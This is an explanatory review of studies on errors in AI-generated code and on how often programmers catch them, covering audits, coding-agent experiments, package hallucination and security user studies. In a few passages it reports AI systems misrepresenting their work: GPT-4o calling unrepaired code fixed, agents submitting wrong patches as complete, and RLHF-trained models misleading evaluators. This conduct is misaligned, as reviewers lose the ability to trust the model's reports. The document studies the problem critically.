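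Reading was still the most common way of judging correctness. Ten participants said they read through an answer and looked for flaws in its logic. Seven said they searched for unfamiliar terms and concepts and read documentation about them.

So the participants did check, though it is unclear how thoroughly. Each saw about nine answers, counting both kinds, and "at least one" could mean one or all nine. The researchers do not report whether people ran the particular answers whose errors they missed. A participant might have skipped the check that would have exposed the error, perhaps because it took too long, or might have run the code on an input that happened to work and accepted the result. A button that runs code automatically could help in the first case, but the second requires a better test.

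The study's design leaves both possibilities open. Four minutes per question left little time for long checks, and the participants were not going to use the code, so they had little to lose from a mistake. The cost-and-benefit account of checking predicts that such participants would run short pieces of code and skip long documentation pages, which is compatible with everything the researchers report.

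### The reasons participants gave

After the 20 minutes, a researcher reviewed the answers with each participant in an interview of about ten minutes and asked those who had missed an error what might have contributed. Seven of the 12 participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Two said that ChatGPT's ability to imitate human answers had made them trust it.

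These reports from people who had just been misled are useful, and they fit the idea that a fluent answer makes readers think an error is less likely. But people often do not know what influenced their judgments. Someone who has just learned that an answer was wrong will look for a reason, and the polished writing is easy to notice. "I didn't think of testing a negative number" is a harder explanation to come up with, because the participant has to know which test was missing.

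In both versions, the researchers nevertheless write that users overlook incorrect information "due to" comprehensive, well-articulated and humanlike answers. The interviews cannot establish that cause, because every wrong answer that participants judged came in ChatGPT's usual style, with no plainly written wrong answer for comparison. Only experiments that change the tone and keep the content the same can separate the effect of tone from that of content.

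Participants also gave style less weight in explaining their preferences than the summary implies. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for preferring an answer, eight named qualities such as conciseness or comprehensiveness, and six named language style. Of those six, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organized prose, and two liked the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

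The participants who blamed their lack of expertise for missing errors may have been right, although the study did not confirm it. The researchers found no significant relation between missing an error and a participant's self-rated knowledge of the topic, but a test with about 35 judgments can detect only a strong relation. Participants could also skip topics they did not know, which would have removed many of the cases in which ignorance was most likely to matter. Expertise may still help a good deal, and the result gives no reason to think that experts are as easily misled as beginners.

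### What the claim about obvious errors rests on

Kabir and colleagues write in the preprint, under the heading "Users get tricked by appearance", that users could identify an error "only when the error in the ChatGPT answer is obvious". They report that users often missed an error or underestimated how serious it was when checking it required an IDE or documentation, and that two of the 12 participants accepted and preferred an answer even though its error was obvious.

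The corresponding passage in the 2024 version is more cautious. Kabir and colleagues keep the observation that users often miss errors when checking means running code or going through long documentation. They leave out the statement that users caught only obvious errors, as well as the two participants who accepted an obvious one. They also soften the preprint's claim that polite, textbook-like writing made "completely wrong answers seem correct", writing instead that it made answers look more convincing, so that participants "lowered their guard" and overlooked some of the misinformation.

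The bolder wording had already appeared in the trade press. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reported that users could identify errors only when they were glaringly obvious.

Neither version gives a detection rate for obvious errors or for hard-to-verify errors. These rates can't be worked out from the overall rate, because very different results would produce the same total. Suppose that 14 of the 35 judgments of wrong answers involved an obvious error and 21 involved a hard-to-verify one. This split and the results in this table are invented.

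| | Obvious errors missed | Hard errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility matters a lot | 2 of 14 (14%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Visibility does not matter | 6 of 14 (43%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |

The researchers watched the sessions, and their description is closer to the first row, but without the counts a reader cannot tell how close.

The distinction between obvious and hard errors may also be circular, because the researchers do not describe sorting the errors before the sessions. If they sorted them afterwards, they knew which errors people had caught, and an error that most people catch is bound to look obvious. Sorting in advance would have avoided this problem, but there were still only five wrong answers. With two or three in each group, any difference in detection could come from the programming language, the length of the code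 or the quality of the human answer beside it. The contrast is therefore something the researchers observed during the sessions, not a measured effect.

The observation is still plausible, and it suggests that polished writing has its effect mainly where the reader has no quick way to find the mistake. ChatGPT's obvious errors came in the same polished prose as its hard-to-verify ones, yet the researchers report that participants mostly rejected the obvious ones, so the prose alone does not seem to have been enough to make people believe an answer. Two participants did accept an obviously wrong answer, but Kabir and colleagues do not report whether they were persuaded by the writing, unfamiliar with the topic or short of time.

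## Audits and incident reports of errors that survive a first run

The Purdue audit covered answers from an early 2023 model. Researchers have since audited code from much newer models, including coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own until they submit a finished change. Most of these audits cover only the code, not the prose around it.

### How the ground truth decides what an audit can count

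To audit generated code, researchers collect programming tasks, have models write code for them, and compare each result with a *ground truth*, the standard for judging whether the code is right. The ground truth may be a compiler, a set of tests, an expert reader or a bug report filed months later. An audit can count only the errors that its ground truth exposes. For example, the pair-counting function with the false comment about ties would pass if researchers only ran it or tested it on "aaab" and "banana", but it would fail a test on "tatagag".

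In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) gave three models 14 prompts for building a program that works out a family tree of species from DNA. They evaluated the resulting code with correctness tests, a code-quality tool, and reviews by volunteer developers. The reviewers raised many problems that the tests could not detect, especially about whether the code was ready for real use. If the tests had checked only the final tree, one early mistake would have failed the whole project, so they had the models save intermediate results and tested those too.

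In a literature review, Gao and colleagues found that studies most often report functional and stability bugs. However, this ranking partly reflects which checks the studies used.

Audits show which errors models make and how often, but not how often people would catch them, because nobody in an audit is relying on the code.

### Errors that come with a message

The largest of the recent audits, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), counts only visible errors. It covers 86,726 programs that either failed to compile (52,669) or stopped with an error while running (34,057). Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems. One of the seven, GPT-4.1-mini, also sorted all the errors by cause, and its labels matched human labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

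The researchers left out programs that ran but gave a wrong output. Their tests could detect such programs, but explaining a wrong output requires working out what the program was meant to do, whereas an error message describes what went wrong. The audit therefore provides little direct evidence about silent errors, though it does show how the choice of programming language can hide them.

| Share of each language's runtime errors | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
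|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric overflow | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Incorrect input processing | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |

Numeric overflow happens when a result is too large for the space the program has reserved for it. In Java, adding 1 to the largest ordinary whole number, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648, and the program keeps running. Rust's debug mode stops the program with an error instead. The low figures for the other three languages may understate how often overflow occurred, since most overflows there would have produced wrong outputs, which the audit did not count. Mistakes in reading input follow a similar pattern. Java and Rust tend to reject input in an unexpected format, while the usual C and C++ functions skip the irregularity and may pass on a wrong value.

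Nogueira and colleagues also gave a model the error message and had it try again. Depending on the kind of runtime error, 4% to 10% of the programs became correct, and 20% to 34% ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. The rest still failed to compile or stopped with an error. For every kind of error reported, these silent errors were at least two and a half times as common as correct programs. When a programmer pastes an error message back into a chatbot and the error disappears, the new code may still give wrong outputs.

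These were mostly small models working on self-contained puzzles, and the researchers note that they left out the most advanced systems. The exact rates probably don't apply to current products.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

Tests can expose wrong outputs only if someone has written a test for that behavior. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three models on 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. Most were bug fixes, with a median length of four lines. The researchers gave each model the old file and the developers' description of the change, put the model's version into the project, and ran the project's own tests where they could. Two doctoral students then judged every change by hand, tracing the code with inputs that triggered the original bug.

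The researchers could test 143 of the changes made by GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, and 124 passed. Across the same seven projects, the students judged only 60 of GPT-4o's changes correct, including any that had no tests to run. So at least 64 of the 124 passing changes, more than half, were wrong. The gap was widest in FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, where all 56 tested changes passed but the students judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 changes correct.

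Faulty repairs pass a project's tests mainly because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the tests check whether old features still work but never try the input that caused the bug. Code that fixes the bug in one place and misses it in another can pass such tests, and so can unchanged code, because the unrepaired program already passed. GPT-4o returned eight FFmpeg files without any repair. In another project, it left three faulty functions untouched, though its reply confidently described the problem as fixed. Anyone who compared the old and new versions would have caught that error in seconds, but to someone who read the reply and then ran the tests, both would have suggested that the repair had worked.

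GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers allowed only one attempt at each change, so newer systems should do better. But the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on the model.

To test for problems that nobody had thought of when the code was written, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, searched open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the second fixed a defect the first had introduced. In one pair, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognizes separate Python installations. The change passed its tests and a review, but 23 days later users reported that Pytest was collecting test files from installed packages, because one common kind of installation lacks the marker file the new code looked for.

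The researchers gave 11 models the first task from each of 212 such pairs, without mentioning the later defect. They then ran both the original tests and the tests that developers had written for the repair. On average, the models passed the original tests on 60.7% of tasks, but both sets on only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked them to fix it, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time.

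One task involved a Python generator, which produces its values only once and is then empty. The requested change made the program read the generator twice, so it got no values the second time. A one-line fix would have prevented this, but none of the 11 models included it.

In 129 of the 212 pairs, the defect gave a wrong result without an error message. Agents solved the task and avoided the defect in 12.5% of these silent cases, compared with 18.5% of the cases that produced an error. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose only tasks on which human developers had already made mistakes. The defects went unrepaired for a median of 88 days. The results are good evidence that agents repeat these mistakes, but they do not show how common such mistakes are in ordinary work.

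### Agents that check their own work

An agent can run its code, read any error messages and write tests before submitting, which should remove most crashes. Its success at removing silent errors depends on whether its tests reflect what the user wanted.

Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four agents five times each on 50 real bugs from five Python projects. He compared how often each agent submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) with how often the patch passed the project's tests. The two columns on wrong patches in the table below are calculated from his rounded figures.

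| Model | Submitted a patch | Passed the tests | Wrong patches per 100 runs | Wrong patches as a share of failed runs | Mehta's silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 32 | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 20 | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56 | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 81 | 99% | 80% |

The last column uses a narrower definition. Mehta counts a failure as silent only if the agent submitted a patch in all five runs of a task and every patch was wrong. That rules out bad luck, but it also leaves out wrong patches on tasks the agent sometimes solved, which look just as finished to the person receiving them. "Silent" here also means only that the agent delivered a patch, so some of the patches may crash as soon as anyone runs them.

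Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly because it often submitted nothing. But he also found that it repeated the same few commands on every task where it never submitted a patch. It may have submitted nothing because it was stuck, without any sign that its solution was wrong.

When an agent failed a task in all five runs, its patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. Mehta concludes that the agent misread the bug the same way each time. If a programmer checks an answer by asking for it again, a matching second answer may only repeat the first misunderstanding. On eight tasks, no model passed in any run. Mehta suggests that those tasks may be misleading, but a test that rejects a valid solution would give the same result.

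Telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing the code barely changed its success rate, which went from 44.4% to 44.0%. The number of tasks on which it failed silently every time dropped from 19 to 16.

Newer agents have the same difficulty. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents series of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents could run code and write tests. After each submission, the researchers ran hidden tests but did not tell the agent the result. When an agent's code passed the agent's own tests, the chance that the agent had missed something was barely lower. An agent that misreads a request can easily write a test based on the same misreading, which its code will then pass. The models also could not reliably catch such mistakes when reviewing finished code.

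An undetected mistake also makes later work worse. On average, the next request was 18 percentage points more likely to fail after an undetected mistake than after correct work. This was partly because the requests that followed mistakes were harder, but agents failed 9 to 19 points less often when they attempted the same requests on the developers' own correct code. A programmer who finds the later failure may look for its cause in the wrong place.

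More elaborate systems can fail in new ways. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compared a simple search agent with a more complex design that had to coordinate its work. The complex design gave no answer in 24.2% of its failures, compared with 12.7% for the simple one. Those failures were obvious, but when the coordination broke down, the complex design still returned a fluent, confident answer in 91% of cases.

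### Invented packages

Chatbots sometimes refer to code that does not exist. In the audit by Chong and colleagues, two models called a function, `hashtable_size`, that was nowhere in the project, and the compiler rejected it. Invented packages are just as easy to notice at first. A package is a library published in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python, and programmers install it by name. If the name isn't in the registry, the installation fails.

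But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask chatbots many programming questions, note which nonexistent packages they recommend, and publish malicious code under one of those names. The next programmer who follows the recommendation will see the installation succeed, without the error message that would have exposed the chatbot's mistake. The package may do what the chatbot described while also copying passwords or giving the attacker access to the computer. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the harmful code arrives through a component that the programmer trusted.

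*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models invent packages, using almost 40,000 answers from each. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate was no better than the 3.59% that an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues found for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model it tested. Commercial models in that study averaged 5.2%.

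Between 2.15% and 3.39% of each model's answers contained at least one invented package. Counting by answer moved GPT-5.4-mini from the highest rate to the lowest, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests, and a refusal contains no invented packages. At a rate of 3%, a programmer who received 50 answers like those in the study would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one invented package, assuming the answers were independent.

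Checking a package usually takes a minute or two. The programmer looks up the name in the registry and checks who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether an established project links to it. Finding the name in the registry is not enough, because an attacker could have registered it. These measurements cover the names that models invent, not how often programmers check them, but there are reasons to expect that few do. More than 95% of the names are real, and a successful installation looks like confirmation. If an agent installs the package, the programmer may never see the name.

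### Applications that worked while their data was exposed

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers reported AI-built applications that worked normally for their users but let strangers read the stored data because the database access rules were flawed.

Many small web applications let code in the visitor's browser connect directly to an online database. The browser identifies the application with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. This is safe only if the database has *row-level security*, rules that limit which records each person may read or change. Suppose a shop keeps all its orders in one table, and its website requests only the logged-in customer's orders.

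| Request | With a correct access rule | With no access rule |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens "My orders" on the website | That customer's orders | That customer's orders |
| A stranger uses the public key to ask for all orders | An error or an empty list | Everyone's orders |

A builder who tries the website sees only the behavior in the first row, which is identical in the two versions. More testing through the website won't help, even with several accounts, because the site never requests anyone else's orders. To see the difference, the builder has to send a request directly to the database without logging in.

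In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz describe finding the database key for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in the site's public code. They note that the key alone did not prove anything was wrong, because some keys for Supabase, the database service, are meant to be public. The test was whether a stranger could use the key to read private data. According to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*, correct access rules would have produced an error or an empty result, but the database returned sensitive records, including keys for controlling some of the site's best-known agents.

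According to SecurityBrief Asia's report on Wiz's findings, the exposed data included about 30,000 email addresses, 1.5 million access keys and thousands of private conversations. Strangers could also change the data. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site, and he secured the database after Wiz contacted him. Agents posted and replied as intended, so someone in his position would have seen no sign that a rule was missing.

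The earlier case involved many applications built with Lovable, a service that builds websites from a user's written description. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports that he and others discovered on March 20, 2025, that such applications often lacked secure access rules. Even if the code in the browser restricted what a visitor could see, an attacker could bypass it and query the database. In a technical note, *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) adds that attackers could also write to some of the databases.

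Palmer first found the problem in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn data into web pages. According to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, a blog post by the software company Superblocks, he then scanned other projects and found 303 unprotected access points in 170 of them. The exposed data included phone numbers and payment details.

Lovable disputes that this is a flaw in its product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the problem as critical but records the company's position that each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. That is hard for customers who have never heard of row-level security, and they are the kind of people who might want software built from a description.

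These reports show that such errors reach the public and that the builders did not catch them in time. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because researchers publish the cases in which they find something. For the same reason, and because human programmers also forget access rules, the incidents do not show that AI-built applications are less safe than others. Nor do they show whether a chatbot's assured manner played any part, since none of the reports describes what the builders read or which checks they considered.

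### Whether silent errors are becoming more common

If better models make fewer visible errors, and agents fix most of those they do make by running their code, then a larger share of the remaining errors should be silent, though the number of silent errors need not rise. In the following invented example, each system answers the same 100 questions.

| | Visible errors | Silent errors | Silent share of all errors | Answers still wrong after a clean run |
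|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 20 | 10 | 33% | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Newer system | 2 | 6 | 75% | 6 of 98 (6%) |

The newer system makes fewer silent errors than the older one, but the share of its errors that are silent is more than twice as high. Its users are better off, but they gain much less from running the code. A clean run lowers the chance of an error from 30% to 12.5% with the older system, and from 8% to 6% with the newer one.

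The evidence that visible errors are declining is fairly strong. In the audit by Nogueira and colleagues, the most recent model, GPT-oss:120b, produced 102 C++ compilation errors with the standard prompt, while the others produced between 347 and 2,486. In *CodeEval* (2026), a collection of test tasks for code-writing models, syntax errors averaged 1.8%, compared with 12.4% for runtime and logic errors. The 12.4% includes crashes, so it is not a figure for silent errors alone.

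It is less certain whether the silent share is rising. In Mehta's results, the share of failures that ended in a wrong patch was 91% for the most successful model, 99% for the least successful, and 40% for Gemini. This share seems to depend more on how readily an agent submits something than on its ability. A low share can also mislead. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested scripts that calculate safety limits for construction work and measured how many of those that ran gave wrong results. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 35.3%, but the study attributes this largely to the model's weak overall performance. If a weak model's scripts crash on the harder tasks, only its scripts for easier tasks are counted.

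The number of silent errors appears to be falling when researchers test what the user asked for. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) failed the hidden tests on 34% of requests, Claude Opus 5 (July) on 19%, and Claude Opus 5.5 (September) on 16%. Some of these failures were consequences of earlier ones. Because the agents had submitted all of this work as complete, the experiment can show that the number of silent errors fell, but not whether their share of all errors changed.

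The results differ for problems that nobody mentioned in the request. The next table uses the figures from Patel and colleagues, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also avoided the later defect | Passed but failed the later tests | Share of passing solutions that failed the later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 6.1% | 12.3% | 67% |
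| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 42.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 53.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 66.0% | 78% |

Stronger models passed the original tests more often, so they also produced more solutions that passed but still contained the later problem. The weakest model produced few such solutions only because most of its code failed the original tests. A better model can therefore leave a programmer with more faulty code that looks finished. The figures exaggerate how often this would happen elsewhere, because a human developer had already made a mistake on every task in this set.

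Silent errors are probably becoming rarer per request but making up a larger share of the errors that remain after an agent has run the code. Their total number could still rise if people ask for much more code, or for larger programs in which one missed mistake affects the next step. These trends are uncertain because no audit here follows the same tasks across several generations of models while counting both visible and silent errors.

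## Experiments on how often programmers catch errors

To measure how many errors programmers miss, researchers need to have them accept or reject code with known faults. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, ran such an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The participants caught about half of the errors.

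### Judging machine-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point in a program. If it is false, Python stops the program with an error message. Some researchers suggest that people could review short machine-written assertions instead of long machine-written programs, but this works only if people notice when an assertion is wrong.

One function in the experiment finds the elements that two lists have in common and returns them sorted, without repeats. With the names shortened, its wrong assertion looks like this:

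```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

This assertion is wrong, although it has code to match every requirement in the description: `sorted` for the order, `x in b` for the common elements, and `count(x) == 1` for the absence of repeats. The count applies to `result`, so the list on the right still includes every copy of a common element from `a`. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the right-hand side is [1, 1], so the assertion fails. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the function's correct assertion recognized it as right.

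The experiment used 26 functions, each with one right and one wrong assertion that GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written for earlier research. In an online survey, participants each judged whether ten assertions were correct, assuming the functions themselves worked, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 5. They spent less than two minutes on a typical assertion, so most of them probably relied on reading the code.

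Participants recognized 73.9% of the right assertions as right and 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their average confidence was close to 4 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether they judged it correctly or not. Their confidence therefore had almost no resolution, so they could not have used it to decide which judgments to check again.

Most assertions came with an explanatory comment. Comments did not make participants more accurate overall, even when the comment described the assertion exactly. Participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none.

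Comments that left out part of what the assertion required seem to have done harm. With these comments, participants were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak, because a difference at least that large would appear about 4% of the time by chance (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. They report no similar drop for comments that were wrong in other ways.

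### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Someone who accepts half of all wrong assertions may lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell right assertions from wrong ones, or may have an *acceptance bias*, a tendency to accept assertions when in doubt, whatever their quality.

Participants accepted 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. The 23-point gap shows that they could tell them apart to some extent, since the two rates would be equal if they couldn't. They also accepted about 62% of all assertions, although the survey was designed so that half were wrong, which shows a bias toward acceptance.

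Results for single functions show why both rates matter. The table converts the accuracy figures for five functions into acceptance rates.

| Function | Accepted the right assertion | Accepted the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (the example above) | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

Participants distinguished well between right and wrong assertions only on `any_int`, where the wrong assertion omitted the requirement that all the numbers be integers. Anyone who compared it with the description could see the omission. Participants rejected the wrong assertion for `match_parens` more often than any other (last column), but they rejected the right one just as often, so they did not distinguish between the two. Each percentage is based on roughly 14 judgments, and the researchers picked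 these functions because their results were extreme.

The Purdue study reports a 39% miss rate but no rate for correct answers, so that figure has the same weakness as the last column on its own.

Signal detection theory, a standard model for yes-or-no judgments, separates the two quantities. In this model, each assertion gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. Right assertions make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reader accepts everything above a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

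d′ = z(0.739) − z(0.510) ≈ 0.6

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and at 0.6 the impressions of right and wrong assertions still overlap heavily. If participants had used a cut-off that favored neither answer, they would have accepted about 62% of the right assertions and 38% of the wrong ones. A warning that only makes people more suspicious moves the cut-off, so they catch more errors but reject more correct work. To catch more errors and reject less correct work, they need better evidence, such as the output of a well-chosen test.

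The cause of the bias is uncertain. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may favor AI-generated statements, or that it may be harder to show that a logical statement is false than to confirm a true one. They did not include human-written assertions, so they cannot tell whether the AI origin mattered. People who look for a fault and find none must also still give an answer, and accepting the assertion is reasonable if they expect most assertions to be right.

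A follow-up in which ten more developers thought aloud as they worked fits the idea that errors take more effort to expose. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion and only occasionally to look for a fault in an assertion that seemed fine. In the main experiment, participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

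### What these rates mean for 100 answers

Suppose a programmer with the same acceptance rates reviews 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 59 | 21 |
| 20 wrong answers | 10 | 10 |

About 15% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers before the review. Two-thirds of the rejected answers are right. The programmer judges 69 answers correctly, but would have judged 80 correctly by accepting every answer unread.

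The earlier formula for the risk that remains after a check assumed that the check never rejects a correct answer. Reading does, so the formula needs another term. If p is the share of wrong answers, d the share of those that the reader catches, and a the share of right answers that the reader accepts, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.2, d = 0.49 and a = 0.739, that gives 14.7%.

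The review catches ten errors and raises 21 false alarms, so it is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm, leaving aside the reading time. At the experiment's pace, reading all 100 would take about three hours. A false alarm does little harm if the programmer only runs another test, but much more if they throw the code away and start again.

The example assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when only one answer in five is wrong. Programmers who rarely see an error may accept answers more readily, as people do with other automated systems that usually work. The rates also depend on what produced the code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model for human approval raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong programs by 18.3 percentage points.

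### Security errors that normal use does not reveal

The wrong assertion for `common` would produce an error message when someone ran it on a list with repeats. Most security weaknesses produce no such message in normal use. In experiments on them, participants usually write code with or without an AI assistant, and researchers then inspect it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied 47 people, mostly students. They gave 33 of them an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and gave the other 14 no assistant. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The table covers the five tasks the researchers analyzed.

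| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number as text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. On the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only whether a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder, `/safedir`. This check works for ordinary file names, but it also accepts `/safedir/../private.txt`, which is outside the folder because the two dots refer to the folder above.

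One participant stopped checking too early on the signing task. The assistant's code produced an error message when run because it lacked a line that loads a library. The participant added the line, tested whether the code produced valid signatures, and submitted it when the tests passed, but it was still insecure. According to Perry and colleagues, the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, so reading the documentation could have exposed errors that running the code did not.

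People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. On the folder task, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant far more than those who wrote secure code (4.0 against 1.5), though only about four people with the assistant wrote secure code. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

In the paper's abstract, the researchers describe the assisted code as significantly less secure, but the overall evidence is weaker than that. When they pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' background, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When they ran the same kind of analysis on single tasks and corrected for the number of tests, they found no significant effect of the assistant. The unassisted group had only 14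 people, so one person's answer changes that group's result by about seven percentage points.

A second experiment from the same year found a smaller effect. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks. Half received suggestions from another Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then searched the code by hand for security weaknesses.

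The researchers used a *non-inferiority test*. An ordinary test may find no difference simply because the study had too few participants. A non-inferiority test checks whether the results rule out harm above a chosen limit. Here, the limit was a rate of severe weaknesses 10% higher than without the assistant. The results ruled out harm above that limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to rule it out for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

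These rates count weaknesses per line of code, and the assisted students wrote more lines. Counting per function gives a slightly different picture.

| Severe weaknesses per function | With suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Functions that also passed the basic tests | 2.24 | 2.14 |

By this count, the assisted students did only slightly worse. The two rows also show that functions that passed the tests contained about as many severe weaknesses as compiled functions in general, so passing was little evidence that a function was secure. One student accepted a suggestion that copied an item's name into a space of limited length without checking that it fitted. The code worked with the short names in the basic tests, but a long name could overwrite other data in memory.

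### Why the two experiments differ

Participants in the study by Perry and colleagues could ask the assistant for a complete solution and copy it, while the assistant in the shopping-list study offered short completions. The assisted students in the shopping-list study wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the weaknesses, so their own code was about as risky as the suggested code.

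The results also depend on the task. Students who wrote C without help already left about two severe weaknesses in each function, which gave the assistant less room to make the code worse. In the five-task experiment, the assistant also did no clear harm in C. It did harm in tasks such as encryption and database access, where a safe method exists but the programmer has to know to ask for it.

The disagreement is partly statistical. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a large increase in weaknesses per line, while the other team looked for a difference in how many people wrote secure answers. Both samples were small. Both sets of results could fit an assistant that does moderate harm on some tasks and almost none on others.

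### Experiments with later assistants

Two papers from 2026 repeat the comparison with newer assistants, and neither finds the harm that appeared with Codex. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small Python website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked every working solution for five common weaknesses and gave a point for each one avoided.

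The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant, but they point in the opposite direction from the Codex results. SQL injection was possible in 21% of the solutions written without AI and about 10% of those written with Gemini. Insecure password storage fell from 40% to 19%, but about 95% of the solutions in every group had a flaw that lets another website send requests in a logged-in user's name. Gemini may help most with well-known weaknesses that have a standard remedy.

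The other experiment gave professionals harder security tasks. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) assigned 44 developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. A common mistake is to accept any certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. The connection still works normally, but an attacker can pose as the server and read the traffic.

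Copilot helped the developers write working code but did not significantly improve its security. Many participants did not realize that their finished code was insecure. Only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that they would evaluate security. Much of the problem therefore began with the requests, before participants judged any answers.

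None of these security experiments gives a false acceptance rate. If a newer assistant suggests safe database code more often, its users will write safer programs even if they notice no more errors than before. To measure detection, the researchers would have to count how many insecure suggestions participants saw and how many of those they rejected or repaired.

### Whether experts catch more errors

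In the assertion experiment, years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of language models did not predict accuracy. But all the participants could read Python, and most had between one and ten years of experience, so the experiment included few beginners, who might have struggled most.

In the Gemini study, developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code, whether or not they used AI. The size of the effect is unclear because Jost and colleagues give two figures, 43% and 23%, for how much the odds of avoiding a weakness rise with the same increase in experience. Eleven of the developers who used Gemini said they relied on their knowledge or experience to judge its suggestions.

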